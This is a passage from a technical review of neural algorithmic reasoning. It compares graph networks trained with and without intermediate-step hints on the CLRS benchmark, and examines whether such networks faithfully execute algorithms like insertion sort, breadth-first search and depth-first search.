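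With this term, the sorting score rose from 90.7% to 98.7% and the standard error fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. The term helped much less elsewhere. Minimum spanning tree problems ask for the set of edges that connects a whole graph with the lowest total weight. Many algorithms for them depend only on the order of the edge weights, so the same method applies, but the score rose only from 92.9% to 93.2% on Kruskal's algorithm and fell from 85.7% to 85.2% on Prim's. For shortest paths, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the steps unchanged, but the network's normalisation already makes such pairs look alike, so the network learns nothing from them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could not easily construct more varied pairs.

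### Using hints to mark what a step can ignore

A few months earlier, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) had used a contrastive loss to improve learning from hints. The method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on a single step of an algorithm usually depending on only a small part of the input. For example, bubble sort running from the left on 2, 1, 3 first compares the 2 with the 1 and swaps them. It does the same on 2, 1, 5, 3, because the extra 5 doesn't affect this step. But on 2, 5, 1, 3, it first compares the 2 with the 5 and leaves them in place.

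Bevilacqua and colleagues split the algorithm's state $X_t$ into a part $X_t^s$ that determines the next step and a part $X_t^c$ that does not. If $Y_{t+1}$ is the next value of a hint, then

$$p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c = x)}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s) = p^{\mathrm{do}(X_t^c = x')}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s)$$

for any $x$ and $x'$. In words, replacing the irrelevant part with anything else leaves the next step unchanged. A network that respected this at every step would not lose its way merely because the input had grown.

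The network only ever sees the whole state, so it has to learn from examples which part matters. Training works as follows:

1. Hint-ReLIC picks a random step in the algorithm's run and enlarges the input in a way that leaves the run unchanged up to that step. Depth-first search in CLRS visits the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour first. One can therefore attach extra nodes with higher numbers to the node that the search is entering.
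2. The network processes both the original input and the enlarged one.
3. A contrastive loss makes the network represent a correct hint, such as "node 2 is the parent of node 4", similarly in both graphs, and differently from wrong alternatives such as "node 7 is the parent of node 4". A further term penalises differences between the probabilities that the network assigns in the two cases.

This loss replaces the usual loss for predicting the next hint. The enlarged inputs have at most one more node than the largest training input, so they are still much smaller than the test inputs. For sorting, Bevilacqua and colleagues added items to the end of the list. This leaves the steps exactly unchanged only for insertion sort, but the method also worked on the other three sorting algorithms.

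Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared all the approaches on the same type of processor. The table shows percentage micro-F1 scores at 64 nodes. The "repaired" column includes the contrastive term for sorting and binary search, and the last row averages the thirteen non-sorting tasks with scores in all four columns.

| Task | Standard hints | Standard no hints | Repaired no hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
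| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 98.7 | 92.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Topological sorting | 87.3 | 84.3 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| All-pairs shortest paths (Floyd–Warshall) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |
| Depth-first search | 39.7 | 33.9 | 34.5 | – |
| Average of thirteen tasks | 83.4 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 92.8 |

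Even without the contrastive term, the repaired network beat standard hints on 14 of 18 tasks. It lost on depth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Floyd–Warshall and Prim's algorithm. The count slightly overstates its advantage, because four of the 14 wins come from a single sorting network. Most of the wins also didn't require the repair, since standard training without hints already beat standard hints on 12 tasks.

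Hint-ReLIC beat the repaired network on nine of the eleven graph tasks where both have a score. Some of those leads were under a point, but it led by 10 points on strongly connected components and by 30 on Floyd–Warshall. The repaired network was clearly better only at sorting. These experiments count against predicting hints directly, but they also show that hints contain useful information that training with the usual loss fails to exploit.

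Part of Hint-ReLIC's gain comes from a simpler change. Whenever a hint has one node pointing to another, Bevilacqua and colleagues also add the reverse pointer as a hint, so that each node has information about which nodes point to it. With the ordinary hint loss, this change alone raised the quicksort score from 70.5% to 85.7% and the heapsort score from 32.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the binary search score from 74.6% to 50.4%. Networks trained with the ordinary loss and reversed pointers beat standard no-hint training on nine of 17 tasks, compared with five without the reversed pointers. The advantage of no-hint training shrinks so much when the hint format changes that it is unlikely to reflect a general disadvantage of following steps.

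### FloydNet with and without hints

*FloydNet* provides a more recent comparison. Its score on CLRS at 64 nodes improved with hints on six tasks and fell on eight. It stayed within half a point on seven more, and on the remaining nine the version with hints ran out of memory. These are the largest differences in each direction:

| Task | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 75.1 |
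| Longest common subsequence | 95.7 | 86.1 |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.9 | 74.5 |
| Matrix chain order | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| Segment intersection | 79.1 | 99.9 |
| Quickselect | 52.6 | 80.3 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.2 | 96.2 |
| Binary search | 24.7 | 94.5 |

Depth-first search gained most from hints, as we would expect if hints do least harm where the steps really have to happen in order. But the losses do not fit this pattern, because neither binary search nor Floyd–Warshall forces a network through a long series of tiny steps. Binary search takes only about six steps on 64 elements but lost 70 points, and Floyd–Warshall updates all pairs of nodes at once in each round but lost 32.

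The networks with hints also had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. *FloydNet* acknowledges that the results therefore reflect these particular configurations and not an intrinsic disadvantage of hints.

On random graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the training size, hints did more harm. *FloydNet* scored 99.3% on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm without hints and 75.2% with them. For minimum spanning trees the scores were 97.6% and 38.9%. Hints had helped with depth-first search at 64 nodes, but at 160 they reduced the share of nodes correct from 60.6% to 26.4%. The hint-trained network had evidently not learned a procedure that works at any size, despite its perfect score at 64 nodes.

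The same comparison includes three older graph networks, which run for the length of the algorithm's trajectory, so a difference in depth is less likely to explain their results. Hints lowered their scores in ten of twelve cases. The effect on Dijkstra's algorithm ranged from 5 points for the PGN to 51 for a recurrent network. These results are better evidence against ordinary hints than *FloydNet*'s own, at least for shortest paths and spanning trees on large graphs.

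*FloydNet* also weakens the main argument for hints, which is that correct answers alone don't determine which procedure a network learns. Training on an unlimited supply of fresh examples instead of a fixed set raised the network's average score over the thirty tasks from 90.1% to 96.6%. On one string-matching task, the score rose from 27% to 99%. Researchers can generate as many correct answers as they like for every CLRS algorithm, so they have less need of hints to make up for scarce data.

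However, that 96.6% average includes ten scores from networks that used hints. *FloydNet* averages 94.8% without hints. In November 2026, *Attention at Absolute Zero* beat both averages with a network trained on answers alone. The network averages 97.0% when trained separately on each task and 97.2% when trained on all thirty together.

### Parallelism, the loss or the architecture?

A network trained without hints can outperform one trained with them for several reasons. It may benefit from being free to compute in parallel. It may learn the answer more easily when it is not also trained to predict dozens of intermediate states. Or its architecture may suit the task better.

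For sorting, the evidence suggests that the problem is the loss rather than the long serial trajectories. Hint-trained networks score 79.9% on bubble sort, 75.3% on insertion sort and only 32.1% on heapsort, although bubble sort has by far the longest trajectory of the four sorting algorithms. Heapsort's hints are more complex because they also describe the heap, a tree in which the algorithm arranges the elements. Hint-ReLIC keeps heapsort's trajectory and the same type of processor but replaces the loss and adds reversed pointers. These changes raise the heapsort score by 63 points, of which the reversed pointers alone account for 17, so having to follow heapsort was not what was wrong with the original training.

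A hint loss can also fail when the trajectory is already parallel. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* examines networks trained on breadth-first search, where the hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. Almost all the training graphs were at most five steps deep. Of 23 networks that differed only in their random seed, six reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on deep, densely connected graphs. After several correct steps, they marked nodes as reached too early.

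Two different changes fixed all six while keeping the hints. One stopped the loss at each step from adjusting the computations of earlier steps. The other removed an input giving each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search does not need and which was unusually high on the dense graphs. But when networks added up the states of each node's neighbours instead of averaging them, 10 of 23 still failed despite the first change. Both the training signal and the architecture therefore affect size generalisation, even with identical hints.

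Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's repair is the most direct evidence that architecture matters, since neither the standard no-hint network nor the repaired one uses hints. On the thirteen non-sorting tasks, dropping the hints raised the average by about 2.5 points, and the repair, even without the contrastive term, raised it by about another 2.5. Better architectures also help networks trained with hints. *Richer Representations* raised the CLRS average of one such network from 83.6% to 88.4%, mainly by improving the encoder. Some designs still depend on hints. According to *Attention at Absolute Zero*, an earlier network with discrete internal states labels only 79% of nodes correctly on breadth-first search without them.

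Depth-first search most clearly separates the effect of architecture from the effect of parallelism. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes two networks trained on it without hints. One carries real numbers from step to step and scores 73.0%. The other rebuilds its state at every step from yes-or-no bits and compares the nodes' positions directly, and it is right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. But it runs for as many steps as the graph has nodes, so it scores 27 points higher without computing any more in parallel.

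The evidence that parallelism itself helps networks learn is weaker. The insertion-sort plot shows that a network without hints can settle on its answer early, and Georgiev and colleagues' timings show that such networks can be much faster. Neither result shows that finishing early makes a network more accurate, and the repaired network sorted equally well with 63 steps and with 2,000. The cleanest test would train the same network, at the same depth and on the same data, with serial hints, with parallel hints and without hints, but none of these experiments does that.

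A network trained without hints does not necessarily find a parallel procedure. *Attention at Absolute Zero* also trains its network to decide whether a set of either-or conditions can all hold at once, a problem called 2-SAT. Detecting a contradiction means following a chain of implications, and the network can in principle double the length of the chains it covers at every step. When first trained with more steps than necessary, it learned a rule that worked only for chains of up to about 24 to 31 implications. With a tighter limit on steps and a lower learning rate, it learned the doubling procedure and handled chains of several hundred implications in 10 to 12 steps. Here the network seems to have needed pressure to use few steps, as well as training that did not prescribe them.

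## Does a network trained on the steps actually follow them?

Comparing networks trained with and without hints shows whether hints improve the answers. It doesn't show whether a network trained on insertion sort's hints is running insertion sort. Researchers can check three things:

- whether the answers are right
- whether the hints that the network predicts at each step match the recorded ones
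- whether the internal computation, meaning the way the network's vectors change from step to step, matches the algorithm

*Faithfulness* is about whether the network's internal computation matches the algorithm. If it does on every input, the hints and answers will be right too. But a network can give right answers with wrong hints, and it can predict the right hints on every tested input without its computation matching the algorithm. A mismatch is possible in CLRS networks because each step passes on the nodes' vectors as well as the predicted hints. The vectors act as working memory, and the hint loss constrains them only through what the hint decoders read.

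### Sorting early and ignoring the hints

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and recorded its output loss and hint loss separately. Over 1,000 training updates, the output loss fell quickly and stayed low, while the hint loss stayed high. The accuracy of one representative hint was low at all 15 steps of a 16-element sort.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then tested how early the answer was available. For 64 lists of 16 numbers, they applied the output decoder to the vectors at every step instead of only the last, without changing the run. The vectors already decoded to a fully sorted list for 5 lists at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. Insertion sort finished at step 14 on the five lists whose last element was already the largest, and at step 15 on the other 59. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this early appearance of the answer *rush-to-output*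 behaviour.

The early answers can't be lucky guesses, because 16 different numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. By step 4, the network had done enough computation to sort half the lists. Nothing in the loss rewards an early answer, since the output loss applies only at the end. But every step uses the same weights, so a processor that sorts as much as it can at each step may be an easy solution for training to find.

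An early answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence of computation. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a small transformer to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph by applying one block repeatedly. Information could travel only one edge per step, so the network could not trace a path between nodes twelve edges apart in a single step. It still scored 65% on such nodes after one step, compared with 50% for chance, when training penalised wrong answers at every step instead of only at the last. Chen suggests that it was guessing from cues such as how many edges the graph had.

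Learning to guess also seems to have displaced the real procedure. On paths of ten edges, twice the longest in training, accuracy was 84% when the network was penalized only at the last step and about 50% when it was penalized at every step. However, the target at each step was the final answer, not an algorithm's intermediate state. The result is a reason not to train a network to answer early, but it is weak evidence for or against hints.

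Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out two limits of their test. It uses the output decoder at steps where the decoder does not normally run, and an early answer does not show which procedure produced it. The network might count how many elements are smaller than each one, have each node look for its predecessor directly, or use a messier method. The decoder may also do some of the sorting, since the vectors contain information about the original values. It cannot do all of the sorting, because it succeeded on only 5 of the 64 lists at step 2.

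The training record is also short. Georgiev and colleagues trained for about 300 times as many updates, so the hint loss might fall with more training. The behaviour may vary between networks, since the hint-trained network in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's 2023 plot settled its pointers more gradually. Still, the low hint accuracy and the early answers together are good evidence that this baseline was not running insertion sort.

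If a network trained with hints makes little use of them, its poor score doesn't show that following serial steps is harmful, because the network mostly didn't follow them. Experiments on hints therefore compare two training signals, but only sometimes compare two ways of computing.

### Matching every hint and still failing

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found the opposite problem in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, where the six breadth-first-search networks that failed had matched every training hint. The researchers call the networks' failure on deep, dense graphs a *premature flood*.

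Their deepest dense graphs are chains of 64 groups of 16 nodes. Every node connects to all the others in its group, and two random edges join each group to the next. The search takes 77 steps on average to cover such a graph. On one of these graphs, a network made no errors until step 16, when it began marking nodes as reached before the search had reached them, and by step 17 it had marked all 1,024. The six networks each marked between 22% and 92% of nodes too early and none too late.

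The last hint is still correct, since a complete search reaches every node. But the required answer is each node's parent, the neighbour from which the search reached it, and that depends on the timing.

Only 156 of the 61,200 nodes in the training graphs were still unreached after step 5. From then on, nearly every target was "reached", so training barely penalised a network whose state drifted towards "reached".

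#### Finding the fault

These networks carry a hidden vector for each node from step to step, along with a yes-or-no mark showing whether the node has been reached. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset the trained networks' hidden vectors to zero every four steps but kept the marks. This completely repaired five of the six failing networks and did not harm the ones that already worked. The sixth flooded by step 5, too early for the resets to help. The fault was therefore in the hidden vectors, which breadth-first search does not need because the marks are its entire state.

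The input giving each node's neighbour count triggered the failures. About 99% of training nodes had 11 neighbours or fewer, while nodes in the dense chains had at least 15. Depth alone did not cause failures, since all six networks gave exact answers on chains made from groups of four or eight nodes and on mazes about 400 steps deep.

Fixing the neighbour count at a typical training value repaired all six networks on the dense chains. Raising it made the flood start earlier. In one network, the flood began after 48 steps when every node's input corresponded to about 13 neighbours, after 16 steps at 15, after 4 at 20 and after 2 at 24. At 15 neighbours, all six networks flooded even in a maze.

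The network may flood because its hidden vectors count steps and the count gets high enough. Alternatively, the vectors may drift towards "reached" only while the neighbour count is unusual. To distinguish these explanations, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi held the input at a typical value for the first 32 steps and then restored the true one. If a network that normally flooded at step 16 were counting steps, it would flood at step 33, as soon as the true input returned. If its vectors were drifting, it would flood at step 48, because the 16 steps would start afresh. It flooded at step 40. By a criterion set in advance, none of the six networks counted steps, three drifted and three fell in between.

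#### Fixes that depend on the design

The main design averages the neighbours' vectors and uses learned gates to decide how much of its old vector each node keeps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also tried summing the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging, and replacing the gates with a *residual update*, which adds the new message to the old vector. The table shows how many of 23 networks failed on the long, dense chains. In the last column, the loss at each step could not adjust the computations of earlier steps.

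| Network | Ordinary training | Loss confined to each step |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | 6 | 0 |
| Main design, no neighbour count | 0 | 0 |
| Main design, 200 dense training graphs added | 0 | 0 |
| Sums, no neighbour count | 15 | 10 |
| Residual update | 23 | 23 |
| Residual update, no neighbour count | 8 | 4 |
| Residual update, 200 dense training graphs added | 1 | 0 |

Adding dense graphs is the only fix that worked, or nearly worked, for both designs it was tried on. The added graphs were at most 15 steps deep, far shallower than the test chains, so the networks did not need training on very long searches. Removing the neighbour count was not enough for the other two designs, and confining the loss to each step made no difference with the residual update. Even for the main design, the drop from six failures to none is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of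 comparisons.

Two remedies from earlier work also had mixed results on the main design. Five networks still failed with the first, which adds training runs in which the loss is backpropagated only to a randomly chosen step. One network still failed with the second, which starts half of each training batch from random hidden vectors.

The problem also occurs in networks that were not built for the experiment. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained three of SALSA-CLRS's own architectures, none of which takes a neighbour count as input. Among the networks that fitted 16-node graphs well, three of seven with the first architecture flooded on the dense chains, as did one of ten with the second and none of eight with the third. The four that failed also flooded in mazes, starting at nearly the same step, so the neighbour count cannot be the trigger. The cause in these networks is unknown.

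Most benchmark graphs are too shallow to reveal such a failure. SALSA-CLRS's random graphs with 800 nodes, for example, are only about four steps deep. Searches on its planar graphs with 1,600 nodes run for about 23 steps, and one of the four networks flooded in 199 of the 200 tested.

The insertion-sort baseline made little use of its hints, while the breadth-first-search networks fitted theirs perfectly but didn't learn a rule that keeps working. Checking the predicted hints on ordinary training inputs would reveal the first problem but not the second. The sorting network needs training in which the hints have more influence on what it computes. The search networks need examples on which the correct rule and the drifting one give different hints, and 200 dense graphs supplied more such examples than 6,000 shallow ones did.

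### Looking at the hidden vectors

Some networks seem to follow their algorithm more closely. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, studied a network trained with hints on the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm. They wanted to know whether two graphs on which the algorithm makes the same choices also produce similar hidden vectors. To create such graphs, they gave each node $v$ an arbitrary number $h(v)$ and changed every edge weight $w(u,v)$ to

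$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v).$$

The numbers for the intermediate nodes cancel along any path, so all paths from the source $s$ to $v$ change in length by the same amount, $h(s) - h(v)$, and the algorithm still selects the same ones. The hidden vectors for graphs related in this way formed clearly separated clusters. These clusters are consistent with a network that tracks the algorithm's choices, but they could also come from one that tracks only the final answer, because graphs with the same choices also have the same answer.

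Mirjanić and colleagues also compared the network's final predictions with those of Bellman-Ford and three faulty versions of it. One used only the weight of the last edge instead of the whole path, one shrank the distances by a constant factor, and one added noise. The network agreed best with the correct algorithm. This rules out a crude greedy rule, but the test compared only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the network follows the algorithm's steps.

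The most informative test changed the number of steps the network ran. Accuracy fell sharply when the network stopped early, and fell less when it ran for too long. Mirjanić and colleagues concluded that the network works on each node at the same step as Bellman-Ford. But some of that agreement comes from the architecture. If messages travel only along a graph's edges, a node cannot use information from five edges away until the fifth round, whatever the network has learned. In the sorting tasks, every node can receive information from every other node in the first round, so the architecture does much less to prevent shortcuts.

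The match with Bellman-Ford was also imperfect. Nearly all the pointers that were wrong at the end had been right at some earlier step. Bellman-Ford keeps a shortest path once it has found one, but the network sometimes switched to another path of nearly the same length. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on sparser graphs, where distances are longer, but recovered when Mirjanić and colleagues scaled the edge weights down. A stronger network handled the longer distances without this scaling.

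Mirjanić and colleagues found that the hidden vectors changed less and less during the run, and suggested using this as a signal to stop. That may not work for every network. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that some maze-solving networks keep cycling through several states even when their answer is correct.

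### Tracing the computation itself

Patterns in hidden vectors are only indirect evidence of what a network computes. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the individual connections that carry out the computation. Its method runs a network on a normal input and a corrupted one, then estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. It assembles the most important connections into a *circuit*, a small part of the network that runs from input to output.

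They applied this to a two-layer network trained to compute shortest-path distances, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Each layer corresponds to one step of Bellman-Ford,

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{u,v}),$$

where $d_v$ is the current distance estimate for node $v$ and the minimum runs over its neighbours. Out of 18,240 connections, the method found a circuit of ten, the same one that earlier theory had predicted for Bellman-Ford. On its own, this circuit had a test error of 0.055, slightly below the whole network's 0.058. With the circuit removed, the error rose above 21,000. Here the internal computation really does match the algorithm.

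He and colleagues then trained a similar network to report whether each node can be reached from the source as well as how far away it is. It was right about reachability on every test graph, including ones far larger than those in training. But it had not learned breadth-first search. It took its internal distance estimate $d$ and computed

$$-0.2927\,d + 2.6463,$$

which is positive when $d$ is below about 9. Every node except the source starts with a placeholder distance of 1,000, so a node that no path has reached falls far above the threshold. The rule works as long as real distances stay small. By the same arithmetic, a reachable node with an internal distance of 10 would count as unreachable, and a test set without such nodes cannot reveal the error.

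Both networks learned from answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether hints would have prevented the shortcut. They were also unusually easy to interpret, with only two layers and very few active connections. In a larger network trained on seven tasks, He and colleagues also found important connections, many of which were shared by related algorithms such as Dijkstra's and Prim's. But these findings are much less precise than the ten-connection circuit, and they don't establish which procedure the larger network runs.

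Another approach is to restrict what a network can carry between steps, which leaves less room for hidden computation. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova force the network's state at each step to be a combination of a few predefined values. They report that such networks, when trained with hints as targets, reproduce the algorithm's steps perfectly.

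## Can a network learn a serial procedure exactly?

Depth-first search is a hard test for a network meant to follow serial steps. Because the search follows one path to its end before backing up, a node's parent can depend on many earlier moves. Suppose node 1 is connected to nodes 2 and 3. Breadth-first search makes node 1 the parent of both. Depth-first search goes to node 2 first, and if a long path leads from there round to node 3, then node 3's parent is the last node before it on that path. Theorists believe this problem is inherently serial, at least when the search has to take neighbours in a fixed order, as it does in CLRS.

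Ordinary graph networks do very badly at depth-first search on graphs larger than those in training, but a few networks now run it without errors, one step at a time. These successes are evidence against the idea that training favours parallel algorithms in general. The successful networks differ from the ones that fail in how they store the algorithm's state and in their training targets.

### Breadth-first against depth-first search

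In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) proposed the *NC-learnability hypothesis*, which is that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, best learns parallel algorithms in NC. They trained graph attention networks on breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford, using graphs of up to 16 nodes, and repeated the training at least 128 times to see how much the results depended on chance.

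On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks were about 99% accurate on all three algorithms. The table shows their average percentage accuracy on larger graphs, with the best network's accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 94.8 (99.7) | 11.8 (21.0) | 86.6 (92.2) |
| Altered hints | 92.9 (95.6) | 11.7 (20.8) | – |
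| No hints | 98.7 (100) | 16.5 (20.6) | 90.1 (91.8) |

Saldyt and Kambhampati altered the hints as controls. Depth-first search has much longer trajectories than breadth-first search, so they rewrote the breadth-first hints to add one neighbour at a time instead of a whole layer. Depth-first search also has more complicated hints, so they cut those down to each node's predecessor and whether the search had visited it. Neither change made much difference, so long or complicated hints are not the main reason for the gap. Removing the hints altogether did not close it either.

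The controls don't isolate seriality, though. Schutz and colleagues report that a standard CLRS run on 64-node test graphs takes 3.4 steps on average for breadth-first search and 192 for depth-first search. Rewriting the breadth-first hints makes the recorded run longer, but the answer still takes only about three rounds of messages to compute, and a network can reach it early whatever the hints prescribe. In depth-first search, however, the later moves depend on the earlier ones. The simplified depth-first hints remove some targets, but the network still needs that information to work out which node to go back to.

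The comparison also includes only one inherently serial algorithm, and that algorithm needs a stack (a record of the nodes the search must return to). Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge that representing this stack may be part of the difficulty. Another limitation is that NC classifies problems, not algorithms: sorting is in NC, but bubble sort is a serial procedure. The results on three graph algorithms therefore don't show whether a network struggles with serial problems or with serial procedures for any problem.

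### Setting the weights by hand

Poor accuracy could mean that a network cannot represent an algorithm, or that training fails to find the right weights. To distinguish these causes, Saldyt and Kambhampati used *neural compilation*, which calculates the weights from a program instead of training them.

The compiled Bellman-Ford network stores four numbers at each node: its distance from the source, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own identity. At each step, the attention mechanism selects the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance, or the node itself if it has no neighbour to update from. The network needs only about 500 parameters. A similar construction runs breadth-first search.

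They then trained networks of this tiny size from 1,024 random starting points. The best reached 88.8% on Bellman-Ford and 99.6% on breadth-first search, even though there are weights that run both algorithms exactly. Further training of the compiled networks lowered their average accuracy to just over 80%. Training can therefore miss an exact implementation of a parallel algorithm too. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that compiled solutions are hard to find because they keep critical information in single numbers, while trained networks tend to spread it over many. They did not compile depth-first search, so their experiments don't establish that the same architecture could run it.

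Saldyt and Kambhampati also used the compiled networks to assess faithfulness. They measured how well the trained networks predicted the hints and how closely their attention matched the compiled version. Neither measure was strongly related to accuracy. Even the breadth-first networks, which got nearly all their answers right, predicted the hints well only in the first few steps, and their attention soon diverged from the compiled pattern.

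The mismatch in attention is the weaker of these two findings, because the compiled network is only one of many sets of weights that can implement the same algorithm. The hint predictions are stronger evidence, but they also depend on the decoders. A network could track which nodes it has reached in a form that its hint decoder decodes poorly.

### Letting nodes record their children

Hint-ReLIC, a network that adds reversed pointers to the hints, had already solved depth-first search exactly in 2023, with a score of 100%. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* reports 47.8% for Ibarz and colleagues' network and 74.3% for G-ForgetNet, which limits the hidden information carried between steps. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* (2024) reports that an improved CLRS network without reversed pointers got no more than 60% of nodes right on 64-node graphs.

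Schutz and colleagues attribute this perfect score to the reversed pointers. When the search finishes with a node, it returns to that node's parent and must determine which node comes next. This may be easier with the reversed hint, which gives the parent a record of its children, than with the ordinary hint, in which each child points to its parent. Bevilacqua and colleagues also changed the loss, so the pointers may not fully explain the score. But the network still follows the serial trajectory, so changing the loss and how the hints represent the state was enough to overcome the difficulty.

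### Carrying only exact states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made a more thorough change in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*. Their network rounds every vector to one of a fixed set of states before the next step begins, so small errors disappear instead of accumulating. One step works as follows:

1. Each node scores its incoming edges and receives a message from the highest-scoring one only. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average, which can become diluted as the number of neighbours grows.
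2. Small networks use the old states and the messages to compute new vectors for the nodes and edges.
3. The network replaces each vector with the best-matching state from the fixed set. During training this choice is soft at first and gradually becomes sharper.
4. A separate module updates any numbers the algorithm needs, such as distances.

Rounding a distance to one of a few states would destroy it, which is why numbers need separate treatment. They can affect the states in only one way. The network marks the edge with the smallest or largest number, and this mark can break a tie between edges whose states are equally important. The module in step 4 can keep, move, add or increment numbers, and the discrete states determine which of these it does. For the number $s_{ij}$ on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, the update is

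$$s_{ij}^{t+1} = \mathrm{inc}(e_{ij}^t) + \mathrm{keep}(e_{ij}^t)\,s_{ij}^t + \mathrm{push}(x_i^t)\,s_i^t,$$

where $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the states of the node and the edge, $s_i$ is the node's own number, and inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1. If a node at distance 7 has an outgoing edge of weight 3, then setting keep and push to 1 and inc to 0 turns the edge's number into 10, the length of the path through that edge. The network has to learn when to add, but not how.

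Exact states also remove the usual drawback of teacher forcing, which is that a network trains on recorded states but runs on its own states at test time. Once a discrete network has learned the transitions, the two sets of states are identical.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a network that rounds its internal states to discrete values. They trained it for 1,000 updates on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600. It got every node right at every size on all six tasks, including depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm. On depth-first search, an ordinary PGN got 82% of nodes right on 16-node graphs but only 23% on 1,600-node graphs, and it got no complete graph right at 80 nodes or more. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks together also got every node right. Without the rounding, the same design did no better than the ordinary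 networks.

#### Checking every transition

A finite set of states makes it possible to prove that a network works on all graphs, which no test set can establish. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives, and that message depends only on discrete states. The possible combinations therefore form a finite table that does not grow with the graph. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states, so its table is tiny.

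Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that every transition in their trained networks matched the algorithm. They also checked that, for each combination of states, marking an edge as having the best number raises its attention score, so ties go to the edge with the best number. These checks guarantee that if the states are correct at one step, they are correct at the next, so a run that starts correctly stays correct on a graph of any size.

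The guarantee applies to a network only after someone has checked it. Training may not find such a network, and the number of steps still comes from the reference algorithm.

Rounding also isn't enough without hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained discrete networks on only the answers to breadth-first search, and none got a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to number the layers around the starting node, so a network with $k$ states could handle only about the first $k$ layers.

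### Insertion sort, one comparison at a time

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that the standard CLRS network reached sorted lists early while neglecting its hints. They then built a discrete network for insertion sort. Their network includes the inner loop that CLRS leaves out, with a separate step for each comparison. A random list of 16 elements needs 60 swaps on average, and one of 128 needs more than 4,000.

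The network trained only on lists of 16. It then sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements correctly, with every intermediate state correct as well. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a long serial procedure and repeat it far beyond the lengths in training. But Mylonas and Spyropoulos supplied a great deal of the procedure themselves:

- a chain of nodes, so that values can move only between neighbouring positions
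- the result of comparing each pair of neighbours, so that the network never has to learn what "larger" means
- six possible node states, which mark roles such as "the value being inserted" or "the next value to insert"
- a separate mechanism for moving values, so that the network only decides when to move them
- the correct states and values as targets at every step
- an extra node that collects information from the whole chain, with a target telling it whether the current insertion is finished

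The last item was necessary. Without a direct target for the extra node, the network sorted 0% of lists, even at the training length. The node waiting to be inserted next cannot determine from its immediate neighbours whether an insertion further along the chain has ended. The extra node receives enough information to determine this, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos expected the state and value targets to train it to do so, but those targets were not enough.

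The network failed because one signal lacked supervision, even though its architecture can represent the right procedure and it had exact states and targets for nearly everything. Unlike Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network, it also uses soft attention, and the extra node averages over every edge in the chain, so enumerating the six states would not prove that it sorts lists of any length.

### Learning only which node comes next

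Schutz and colleagues moved even more of the algorithm into ordinary code. Their framework, GNARL, treats an algorithm as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. GNARL passes no hidden vectors from one step to the next. For depth-first search, the network picks a node and then one of its neighbours, and the code records the new parent and marks the neighbour as visited.

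For depth-first search, GNARL uses *behavioural cloning*, which trains the network to choose the same actions as an expert algorithm. When several moves are valid, the expert gives them equal probability. GNARL counts any valid depth-first search as correct, whereas CLRS accepts only the one that takes neighbours in a fixed order.

The table shows the percentage of 64-node graphs for which the entire solution was correct.

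| Algorithm | Ibarz and colleagues' network | GNARL |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 24.2 | 100 |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4 | 93.6 |
| Prim's algorithm | 2.6 | 59.0 |

Accepting any valid order explains a little of the improvement. The older network never matched the fixed-order answer for a whole graph, but about a quarter of its answers were valid searches in some other order. Allowing several answers doesn't make the task easy to learn, though. The networks in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, which were also meant to produce any valid search, got only 3% of graphs right at this size.

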